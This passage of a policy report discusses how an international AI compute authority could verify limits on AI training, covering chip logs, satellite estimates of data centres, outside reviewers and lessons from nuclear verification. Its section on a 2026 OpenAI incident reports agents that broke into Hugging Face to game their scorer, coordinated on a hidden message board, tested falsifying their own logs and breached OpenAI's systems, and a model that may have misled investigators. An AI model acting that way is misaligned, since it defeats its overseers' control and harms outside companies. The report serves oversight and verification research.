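For everything else, the operator could keep a log of what its chips did. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. If the confirmed work used nearly all the available chip time, too little would be left for a banned run.

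By the figures in the draft treaty, 100,000 H100s could reach the upper limit in about 2.8 hours. That is 0.4 per cent of a month, so inspectors would need to account for more than 99.6 per cent of the chips' time each month. IAEA inspectors face much the same problem at a large plutonium plant, where measurement error can hide enough material for a bomb.

Slowing the connections between chips might help limit large-scale training, because chips exchange far more data when they train a large model together than when they run one to answer users' questions. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The chips would remain useful for running models but would be poor at large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because inspectors wouldn't need to see any code, though researchers are learning to train models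 across distant sites, which could make the limit less effective.

Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could back each other up. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are national intelligence, whistleblowing and interviews with staff. They expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The human methods could start much sooner, but they depend on someone involved in a secret project talking about it or lying badly enough to give it away.

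The authority would also investigate suspected hidden sites. Under the draft, a government with credible evidence could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other could still use its intelligence agencies and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force, which the draft permits against a country developing superintelligence.

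### What would the authority have to keep secret?

| Secret | How the authority would get it | Who could suffer if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work | It could ask for copies of models trained under monitoring | The developer, and the public if the model is dangerous |
| Training methods and data | Governments would submit code and data before a monitored run | The developer, and people whose medical or bank records are in the data |
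| Site layouts | Inspectors would see them | The operator and the host country, which could face theft, sabotage or attack |
| Chip counts | Governments would report them | The host country and the owners, whose rivals would learn how much they can compute |
| Detection limits | Its staff would learn them from tests and experience | Every country relying on the agreement, because a cheat could stay just below them |

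Model weights need the strongest protection, because anyone who copies them has the finished model and nobody can take it back. The draft bars inspectors from carrying storage devices out of a training site, but it lets the authority request copies of the models it monitors, including the final version. An authority that often requested copies would become an attractive target for thieves. A leak of training methods could damage the agreement as well as the developer, since a better method lets someone build the same model with fewer chips.

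Governments may fear that the site layouts they declare will be used to plan attacks, as Iran has often said about its nuclear plants. Scher and colleagues' proposal may add to that fear, since they want chips concentrated in fewer places partly because such sites are "easier to surveil and disable". For a large commercial data centre, hiding the location or rough chip count would achieve little, because the owner has often announced the location and outsiders can estimate the count. Military sites have a stronger case for keeping both secret.

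Secrecy about detection limits would cause outsiders the most trouble. If the authority reports that it found no hidden data centres, readers need to know how large a data centre it could have missed. The draft's estimates are already public. Sites with 100,000 H100s should be easy to find, and sites with 10,000 probably would be too. Detection is uncertain at 1,000 and expected to be difficult below 100. An AI compute authority could publish a general figure, as the CTBTO does for nuclear tests, and keep secret which sensors had failed or which regions it watched least.

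The authority would also know the names of whistleblowers, who could lose their jobs, freedom or lives if identified. Outsiders rarely need these names to judge the authority's work.

### What do the proposals offer outsiders?

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement gives NGOs and independent experts no formal role. It does not provide for observers, an outside review panel or a regular public report. Governments would hold a review conference every three years, but only parties to the agreement are invited.

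Even most member governments would know relatively little. The authority would pass everything it received or produced to the United States and China, which could share sensitive information with other members they selected. The two countries would also appoint the authority's head, fund its regular budget and be able to veto its decisions, unless they admitted others to the Council.

One argument for this arrangement is that two rivals with full access to the data and large intelligence agencies would watch the authority closely, and neither would want it to be lenient with the other. Neither could easily leave the work to others, as members of the IAEA's much larger Board can. But the two powers would sometimes want the same leniency. Both have military data centres, for example, and the draft allows lighter physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security. If both preferred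 less thorough inspections, a country outside the Council could do little about it.

The draft allows for some public disclosure. A state that uses force or sabotage to stop a project would have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would end its action. Outsiders could compare that statement with satellite images. The authority's head could also release detailed information from the authority's tests of AI models if that might reduce the risk of human extinction. But nobody could require the head to do so, and the condition wouldn't obviously cover an embarrassing mistake.

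The paper defends this clause on the grounds that confidentiality rules haven't stopped the IAEA from publishing regular and detailed reports. That description is generous, since the agency still withholds most of its annual report on safeguards. If the drafters of an AI treaty copied the IAEA's rules and expected openness, they would probably be disappointed.

Outside analysts might also count as whistleblowers under the draft. It protects "researchers" and other people with relevant information who report a violation in good faith, which could include someone who spots an undeclared data centre in a satellite image. It covers reports to the authority or a member government but doesn't mention protection for publishing. The protection is aimed at reports of hidden chips, banned training and false declarations, so it would help citizens watch states but not the authority itself.

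The steps that Scher and colleagues suggest governments could take now include NGO projects to build expertise, and funding for trials of verification with satellite data and other open sources. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six methods, and describe whistleblowing as "non-public". They worry that verification could concentrate information and power, so they suggest limiting it to very large uses of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Scher and Thiergart treat verification as a problem for the American and Chinese governments, each trying to check that the other is keeping a bilateral agreement.

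### From cooling fans to chips

Outsiders have started counting data centres without waiting for an authority. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a database that estimates each site's power, computing capacity and cost. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Other groups do similar work, but at least one, the consultancy SemiAnalysis, sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

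Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure AI data centres. They start from news stories, company announcements and images of freshly cleared land. From above, an AI data centre can look like a warehouse, so they check for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Building permits supply some of the missing details. A company that installs diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may list their number and power.

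Cooling equipment is the most useful clue to a site's size, because nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat. At a Google building in Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, they used their model to estimate 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit gave the towers' water flow, which converts to almost the same figure.

The method can also produce large errors. Its first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They now estimate that 80 per cent of their figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

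Their best-known case is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When Musk announced that it had reached one gigawatt, an Epoch AI image suggested that it had only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site kept growing, and by June 2026 estimates based on cooling, power generation and a company filing all fell between 830 and 900 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*. Later that summer, Epoch AI estimated 946 MW.

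That figure covers only the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that a whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much, so anyone who worked from the total electricity supply would overestimate the number of chips. Starting from the computing power, the number is

N = P / (c × 1.74)

Here P is the power of the computing equipment and c is the rated power of one chip. The factor of 1.74 allows for the other parts of the servers and the network. Epoch AI thinks the site uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips but doesn't say in what proportions. Taking about 1,000 watts for a B200 and 1,400 for the most power-hungry B300s gives these numbers:

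| Computing power | If all chips are B200s | If all chips are B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 676 MW (if the estimate is 1.4 times too high) | 390,000 | 280,000 |
| 946 MW (the estimate) | 540,000 | 390,000 |
| 1,324 MW (if the estimate is 1.4 times too low) | 760,000 | 540,000 |

The most likely range is 390,000 to 540,000 chips. The outer figures are less plausible because several kinds of evidence agree on the site's power. According to the company filing, at least 220,000 processors use over 400 MW, or about 1.8 kilowatts each. At that rate, 946 MW would supply about 520,000 chips, near the top of the range. An authority with a register could give the exact number, but outsiders could still tell that a government's declaration of only 100,000 was too low.

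Outsiders couldn't tell what the chips were computing. The site's cooling fans would look the same whether the chips were being used for banned training or to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, counting each of the newer chips as more than one H100. If all the chips worked together, they could reach the draft treaty's threshold for banned training in about 15 minutes. The site has three known users, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, and Epoch AI warns that a data centre may run many jobs at once.

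Outsiders also miss many sites. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but thought the share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. Sites that use less than 100 MW are harder to find. By the formula above, one of these could hold more than 40,000 modern chips, while the draft treaty would require registration of anything larger than 16 H100s. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

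Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where many local governments put permits online. The researchers can study Chinese sites too, and estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. But under an American–Chinese agreement, outsiders would probably notice a missing American site more easily than a missing Chinese one, and China could fairly call that lopsided. Outsiders would also depend on companies that sell satellite images, and these companies withheld many pictures of Iran in 2026.

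### Testing the register with a second list

Outsiders can use even a partial list of data centres to estimate how complete the authority's register is. In a hypothetical case, the authority has registered 400 data centres, and outsiders working independently have found 120, of which 108 are on the register. That overlap suggests the register covers about 90% of all data centres, or 400 out of roughly 444. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

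If the 120 sites are a fair sample of all data centres, the register contains about 108/120, or 90 per cent, of the total. The total is then

400 × 120 / 108 ≈ 444

So about 44 sites are missing from the register. The outsiders know where 12 of them are, and the other 32 or so are on neither list. Allowing only for chance, the true total number of sites could be anywhere from about 420 to 470.

The two sides would have to agree on what counts as one site before comparing their lists. Epoch AI usually treats buildings less than 10 km apart as a single data centre if they share an owner or operator, while a register might list them separately. If six of the 12 apparent gaps were registered under other names, coverage would rise to 95 per cent and the estimated total would fall to 421.

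A more serious problem is that the authority and the outsiders may miss the same kind of site. Suppose both have missed another 100 data centres, all in ordinary buildings with no visible cooling equipment. The real total is then 544, and the register covers only 74 per cent of it. But the comparison still gives 108 out of 120, or 90 per cent. Finding more sites of the familiar kind would narrow the margin of error around that estimate but would not correct it for the missing sites.

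Outsiders and the authority could easily miss the same sites. A large commercial data centre is likely to appear on both their lists, because its owner announces it to investors and reports it to the government. A secret military project would try to stay off both. Scher and colleagues suggest that a state could hide chips in a converted aluminium smelter, which already draws enough electricity. An outsider looking for new substations would miss it, and the authority might too if the government hadn't declared it.

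The test would be more useful if outsiders ran it separately for large and small sites, since a register could include nearly every large data centre but only half of the small ones. They should also weight each site by its number of chips, because missing 44 sites with a few hundred chips each would matter much less than missing one the size of Colossus 2.

A list from a source that doesn't depend on seeing buildings would also help. Epoch AI estimates its own coverage by comparing the computing capacity it has found with a database of chip sales. Outsiders could check an authority's register the same way, and a large gap would point to hidden chips even if nobody had seen the buildings that held them. Smuggling would make it harder to tell which country had them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

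Outsiders would still need to find out which of their 120 sites were on the register. The authority could publish the whole register, let vetted reviewers compare the two lists in private, or use cryptography to confirm whether each site is registered without revealing the others.

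## Which outsiders could be given access to an AI compute authority, and on what terms?

To compare an outside list of data centres with the authority's register, reviewers would have to see the register, which governments might want to keep secret. Nobody has written rules for such reviewers. The closest working examples are at AI companies, two of which let outside researchers work in their offices in 2026. Two European Union laws also give independent experts a role in supervising technology companies.

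### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms on which they worked.

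They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had reported gaps in the data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down, or search the company's systems themselves.

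They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been set impossible tasks and were trying to trick the program that would score them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents also ran small, successful tests of falsifying the record of their own actions, so inspectors may not be able to rely on a data centre's logs.

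OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also didn't cover the company's safeguards or its internal inquiry. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model once overlooked a large amount of data and another time reported nonexistent differences between datasets. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

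OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. But the investigators could say publicly whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they reported that, except where noted, the redactions had not.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Its staff acknowledge that knowing their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be gentle, even if the company doesn't pay them.

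In July, shortly before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, METR acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). At the end of the month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

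Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

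Anthropic also chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November that give them much less access than an employee has. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests,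 and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although whether a verification body keeps its commitments would be the main question for anyone reviewing it.

If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved for interviews contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read staff's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the assessors' limited access. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism.

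Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals probably made other staff more cautious.

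A separate METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows how redaction can limit outside review. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that redactions limited how precisely METR could explain its estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster.

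That second reason would apply to an AI compute authority too. A reviewer might find that a limit on training runs had stopped working because someone had discovered a more efficient method, and a full explanation would spread the method.

### A regulator in between

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, to study risks such as harm to children. Access used to depend on what the platforms volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Now a national regulator assesses the researcher and passes the request to the company. Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the final decision.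 In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán says it expects a high volume of applications because many platforms are based in Ireland.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator makes the final decision.

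Researchers have been able to make these requests since 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* reports that the European Commission and national regulators have met with the platforms to support the first requests. It is too early to know how often trade-secret objections will succeed.

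Under Article 68 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission selects independent experts for a scientific panel. They may not take instructions from anyone, must keep what they learn confidential and must publish a declaration of their interests. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that the model meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons.

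The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel can't demand information itself, although it can ask the Commission to do so. The experts can therefore alert an authority that has the power to act, which most outside watchdogs can't do. But Article 90 doesn't provide for publishing the alert, so the public may never learn of it.

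| Arrangement | Who is checked | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation, summer 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | Agents' messages and transcripts from set dates | METR, but OpenAI can redact anything non-public |
| METR as embedded evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what the company's risk teams see, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
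| Apollo as embedded assessor | OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and OpenAI's confirmation of what staff said |
| Vetted researchers under Article 40 | Large platforms and search engines | A national regulator | Data specified in an approved request | The researcher, who must publish results |
| AI Act scientific panel | Developers of general-purpose AI models | The European Commission | Information the Commission agrees to obtain, besides public material | No right to publish alerts under Article 90 |

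### Analysis: reviewers among rival states

All five arrangements check companies, whereas an AI compute authority would hold the secrets of governments that distrust each other. No existing case shows how outsiders could review such a body's work on AI, so this section reasons by analogy from the five arrangements.

Security clearance would be the first difficulty. A reviewer might have to read both American and Chinese files, and China would be unlikely to trust an American clearance. If every government had to clear every reviewer, any government could veto a reviewer. The authority's own security office could vet reviewers using evidence from governments, but the authority would then be helping to choose its critics. A separate appointments panel could make the final decision and treat the security office's report as advice.

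If every member government has a veto, most candidates can be excluded even when each government objects to only a few. Suppose an authority had 30 member governments and each objected to 5 per cent of candidates, independently of the others. Only about 21 per cent of candidates (0.95³⁰) would be accepted. In practice the objections would overlap, so more would be accepted, but they would tend to be people who had never annoyed a government. At the OPCW, a few unexplained objections have kept NGOs out of a public meeting, where much less is at stake than in access to an AI compute authority.

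Governments will still want a way to block a reviewer they believe is a spy. Each could object to one or two candidates per round of appointments without giving reasons. To object to more, it would have to show its evidence to the appointments panel in confidence. The authority should publish the number of objections and which governments made them, even if it withholds the candidates' names for their protection.

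A balance of nationalities would matter too. The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly American and British, and China would have good reason to reject a panel made up of them. One American and one Chinese reviewer could read each sensitive file together, so that neither could misreport it without the other noticing. But if both powers preferred light inspections of their military data centres, American and Chinese reviewers might feel pressure to overlook how light the inspections were. Reviewers from other countries would be more likely to object, and their governments would otherwise receive little information under the draft treaty.

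Reviewers would also need legal protection, including from their own governments. China has reportedly accused an American seismologist of spying in a case centred on a research paper. The UN already gives its outside experts immunity for what they say and write on a mission. In 1999 the International Court of Justice confirmed that this immunity covered Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer whom companies had sued in his own country over an interview he gave as a UN expert.

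Immunity shouldn't protect a reviewer who sells secrets, so somebody must be able to lift it. At the UN, the Secretary-General can do this. The equivalent in an AI compute authority would be its head, but the reviewer may be criticising the head's work, so the appointments panel would be a safer choice.

### Analysis: terms of appointment and publication

Reviewers who hope for another contract have a reason to avoid offending the authority. A single term of perhaps five years would remove that incentive and give them time to learn how the inspectors work, which Apollo can hardly do in four months. The authority should be able to dismiss them only for a proven breach of their duties, and a body outside the secretariat should judge the evidence.

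The reviewers' funding could come from a fixed share of members' contributions, set for the whole term and paid into a separate account so that neither the secretariat nor the governing body could reduce it after an unwelcome report. The budget would have to cover computing as well as salaries. An authority's logs, like the transcripts at OpenAI, would be far too long for people to read, so reviewers would need AI tools that both Washington and Beijing trusted with the contents. Two models from rival countries could analyze the same sample, and people could examine the cases where the results differed.

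Reviewers would also need a standing right to request documents and interview staff in private. After METR pointed out gaps in the data it had received, OpenAI gave it more, but OpenAI was free to refuse. Inspectors should be protected from dismissal for answering questions, or reviewers will hear mainly from staff chosen by management.

Publication is the hardest term to agree on. A workable rule might give the authority and its members 60 days to identify any passage that would reveal a protected secret and to say what kind of secret it is. They couldn't object to a passage just because it was unfavourable, a limit that Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already contains. If nobody objected by then, the reviewers could publish. An adjudicator with access to the full text would settle disputes by a fixed date.

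According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's current safety policy requires an independent third party to review the company's risk report if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges that it has "significantly redacted" the report. A compute authority's version of this rule would work better if reviewers could call in the adjudicator themselves.

Some conclusions are dangerous to publish even without the supporting details. If reviewers found that inspectors could not detect sites of a certain size in one region, publishing this would help a cheat choose where to build. The reviewers could report it to all member governments immediately and to the public after a set period for fixing the weakness. But a member government might be the cheat, so in rare cases even the report to governments would have to leave out the region.

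The authority should have to publish a notice whenever it refuses a reviewer, a document or an interview. The notice could be as short as "one request for inspection records refused, on grounds of site security". Readers would at least know where the review was incomplete, and a growing number of refusals would be evidence of a problem.

### Analysis: does every extra reader make a leak more likely?

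Governments could reasonably object that each new reviewer is another person whom a spy can bribe, threaten or hack. Even a small risk per person becomes substantial across a whole panel. With an invented leak rate of 0.5 per cent per reviewer per year, the chance of at least one leak from a panel of 20 over five years would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

Small organisations are also attractive targets. METR tests its security annually and automatically escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Attackers still stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service would be much more capable, so outside reviewers should read an AI compute authority's secret files only on the authority's premises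 and machines.

The better answer is to divide access by task, since few checks require everything:

| Task | What the reviewer would need | What the reviewer could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the register with outside lists | Locations and approximate sizes of registered sites | Model weights, training code |
| Check inspectors' re-runs of logged work | A random sample of logs, code and results, read on site | Site layouts, national chip totals |
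| Look for unequal treatment | Dates of requests, visits and refusals for each country | Almost all technical data |
| Test claims about what inspectors can detect | Results of trials with sites hidden on purpose | Whistleblowers' names |

If each of the 20 reviewers saw only a fifth of the material, the chance of at least one leak would still be 39 per cent, but no single reviewer could leak more than that fifth. The damage would often be even smaller, because the files on unequal treatment contain little that would help a thief build a model. For some tasks, the authority might be able to prove its results without letting any human reviewer read the material.

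Dividing access among reviewers makes some mistakes harder to catch. The investigators at OpenAI understood the attack only by tracing messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them, which they couldn't have done if one person had seen the messages and another the transcripts. At the OPCW, the inspector who disputed the Douma findings had not seen the witness interviews or the laboratory results. A reviewer who sees only the re-run logs could be as confident as that inspector and as poorly placed to judge the whole case. Two or three members of the panel would therefore need access to all the tasks, and governments will probably argue longest over who those members are.

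## How could an AI compute authority prove its work without revealing its data?

Outside reviewers might be able to carry out some checks on an AI compute authority without reading secret files. Arms control researchers have worked on this problem for decades because an inspector who has to confirm that a country is dismantling a real nuclear warhead can't look inside it. The design is a military secret, and the NPT forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build such weapons.

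### Torland's ten bombs

Britain and Norway began working on the problem together in 2007, the first time a country with nuclear weapons had tried this with a country that had none. Their researchers built an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and reveals only an agreed answer. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes how a detector recorded the gamma rays from a sealed container and an electronic unit compared their energies with those of the material the host had declared. A green light meant the material was there, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted the readings.

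A host could rig such a device to show green, and inspectors could rig it to store the readings. So the two countries designed it together, and each built one prototype from ordinary commercial parts that either side could easily inspect for changes.

Britain and Norway tried it out in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise based on an invented treaty. "Torland" had promised to dismantle its ten "Odin" bombs, and inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons, came to monitor the dismantling of one. To avoid passing on real secrets, the countries swapped roles, so Norwegians guarded the bomb and Britons inspected it. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

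Torland's staff took the bomb apart without the inspectors watching. The inspectors checked the area for radioactive material beforehand, sealed it, and monitored everyone and everything that went in or out. They set glitter at random in glue on the seals and photographed the patterns so they would notice if somebody swapped a seal. They used the information barrier on the bomb's container at the start and after each stage. It showed green all four times, and they reported high confidence that the objects Torland had declared had gone through the whole process.

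### What VERTIC noticed

The inspectors couldn't confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The barrier checked for only one radioactive material, so a lump of it in a box would also have turned the light green. Torland supplied documents with serial numbers, but a host can forge those. Inspectors can track an object carefully without having established what it is, which specialists call the initialisation problem.

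Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. Torland had covered some of its tools to hide their shape, and the covers could also have hidden a container for smuggling material out. Torland also supplied all the equipment for the secret area, and nobody checked during the exercise that it was genuine.

VERTIC had helped start the project and acted as its independent observer. Its report, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), describes one failure more bluntly than the governments did. The two sides had agreed that Torland's staff would take all the measurements, but Torland had too few staff to do this and escort the visitors. The governments wrote that some inspectors had had the opportunity to take measurements unsupervised. Cliff and colleagues wrote that the inspectors had taken all the measurements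 themselves, and that Torland had "lost control over a major aspect of the verification process".

They also point out that nobody tried to cheat in the exercise, whereas an American field test in 1967 had included staged evasion. Luvania therefore became highly confident without having to detect any cheating.

The Carnegie Corporation paid for VERTIC's report, but VERTIC's other funders at the time included the British and Norwegian foreign ministries and a Norwegian agency that took part in the project. The report still criticised both sides. An AI compute authority could invite a similar observer to trials of its methods before it held any real secrets.

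Another exercise took place in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with Norwegians as the inspectors. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts withheld the building's plans and wouldn't discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors couldn't identify the routes someone might use to remove material and left with an incomplete understanding of the site.

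The information barrier improved. In 2012 researchers tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. It could now check whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium was above an agreed level, as it would be in weapons material. In 2015, eight years after the two governments began, they still described it as a research tool.

Other countries have since joined such exercises. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes one called NuDiVe, in which teams practised removing simulated nuclear material in real time. The inspectors' leader said the hands-on work had revealed problems nobody had foreseen, such as managing time.

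### Comparing two warheads without seeing either

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, objects to information barriers because they make inspection equipment more complicated. That makes it harder for the host to confirm that the equipment leaks nothing, and for the inspectors to confirm that its results are correct.

The three researchers proposed a different test in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced it in the 1980s for digital information.

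For the warhead test, inspectors need a reference warhead that they know is genuine to compare with the other warhead. Neutrons sent through a warhead onto a set of detectors would produce something like an X-ray picture, which would reveal the design. So the host first secretly loads the detectors with the negative of that picture, putting high counts where few neutrons will arrive and low counts where many will. If the warhead is genuine, the picture and its negative add up to the same number everywhere, and the inspectors see a blank image.

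In the simulations shown by Glaser (2015), a genuine warhead should bring the total at each detector to 5,000 counts. For example, the host might load 4,000 counts at one detector, and a genuine warhead might add 1,000. If a fake let through 1,500 neutrons there, the total would be 5,500. A count of 5,000 normally varies by about 71 (its square root), so an extra 500 would be obvious.

A dishonest host could load the detectors with the negative of the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on which warhead. A host with a fake would need one set to match the fake and the other to match the reference, and the inspector would have only a one-in-two chance of pairing them that way. With fresh detectors for each round, the chance of escaping detection in five rounds is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

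The 2014 results came from calculations. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, examined the idea in a tabletop exercise that September. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and his colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, demonstrated it with real objects, though not warheads. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports that their method could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Their detectors used a liquid that forms bubbles when neutrons hit it, so they had no electronics to tamper with.

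The initialisation problem remains, because two identical fakes would pass. Inspectors could reduce it by picking the reference warhead at random from missiles on duty, where a country has good reason to keep real warheads.

### Public codes for secret orders

An AI compute authority's records would be digital, so it could use the mathematical versions of these ideas. The most relevant design comes from outside arms control. American police can ask a judge to order a company to hand over a user's data. Judges often seal these orders, keeping them secret for a time so that the suspect doesn't find out, and frequently forget to unseal them. In 2016 Google received 27,850 such requests from American law enforcement, affecting 57,392 accounts, and the public knows this only because Google chose to publish the figures.

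In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park, Goldwasser and colleagues (2018) set out to show the public that the people involved were following the rules, without warning any suspects. Goldwasser and Park had already suggested using cryptography to hold governments to account for secret laws in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*.

The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, a published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it. A computer calculates the code from the document and a long random number. Nobody can work out the document from the code, and the document's author can't later produce a different document that fits it. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely wordings, compute the code for each and look for a match. To prove what the document said, the author releases it along with the random number, and anyone can repeat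 the calculation to check that it gives the same code.

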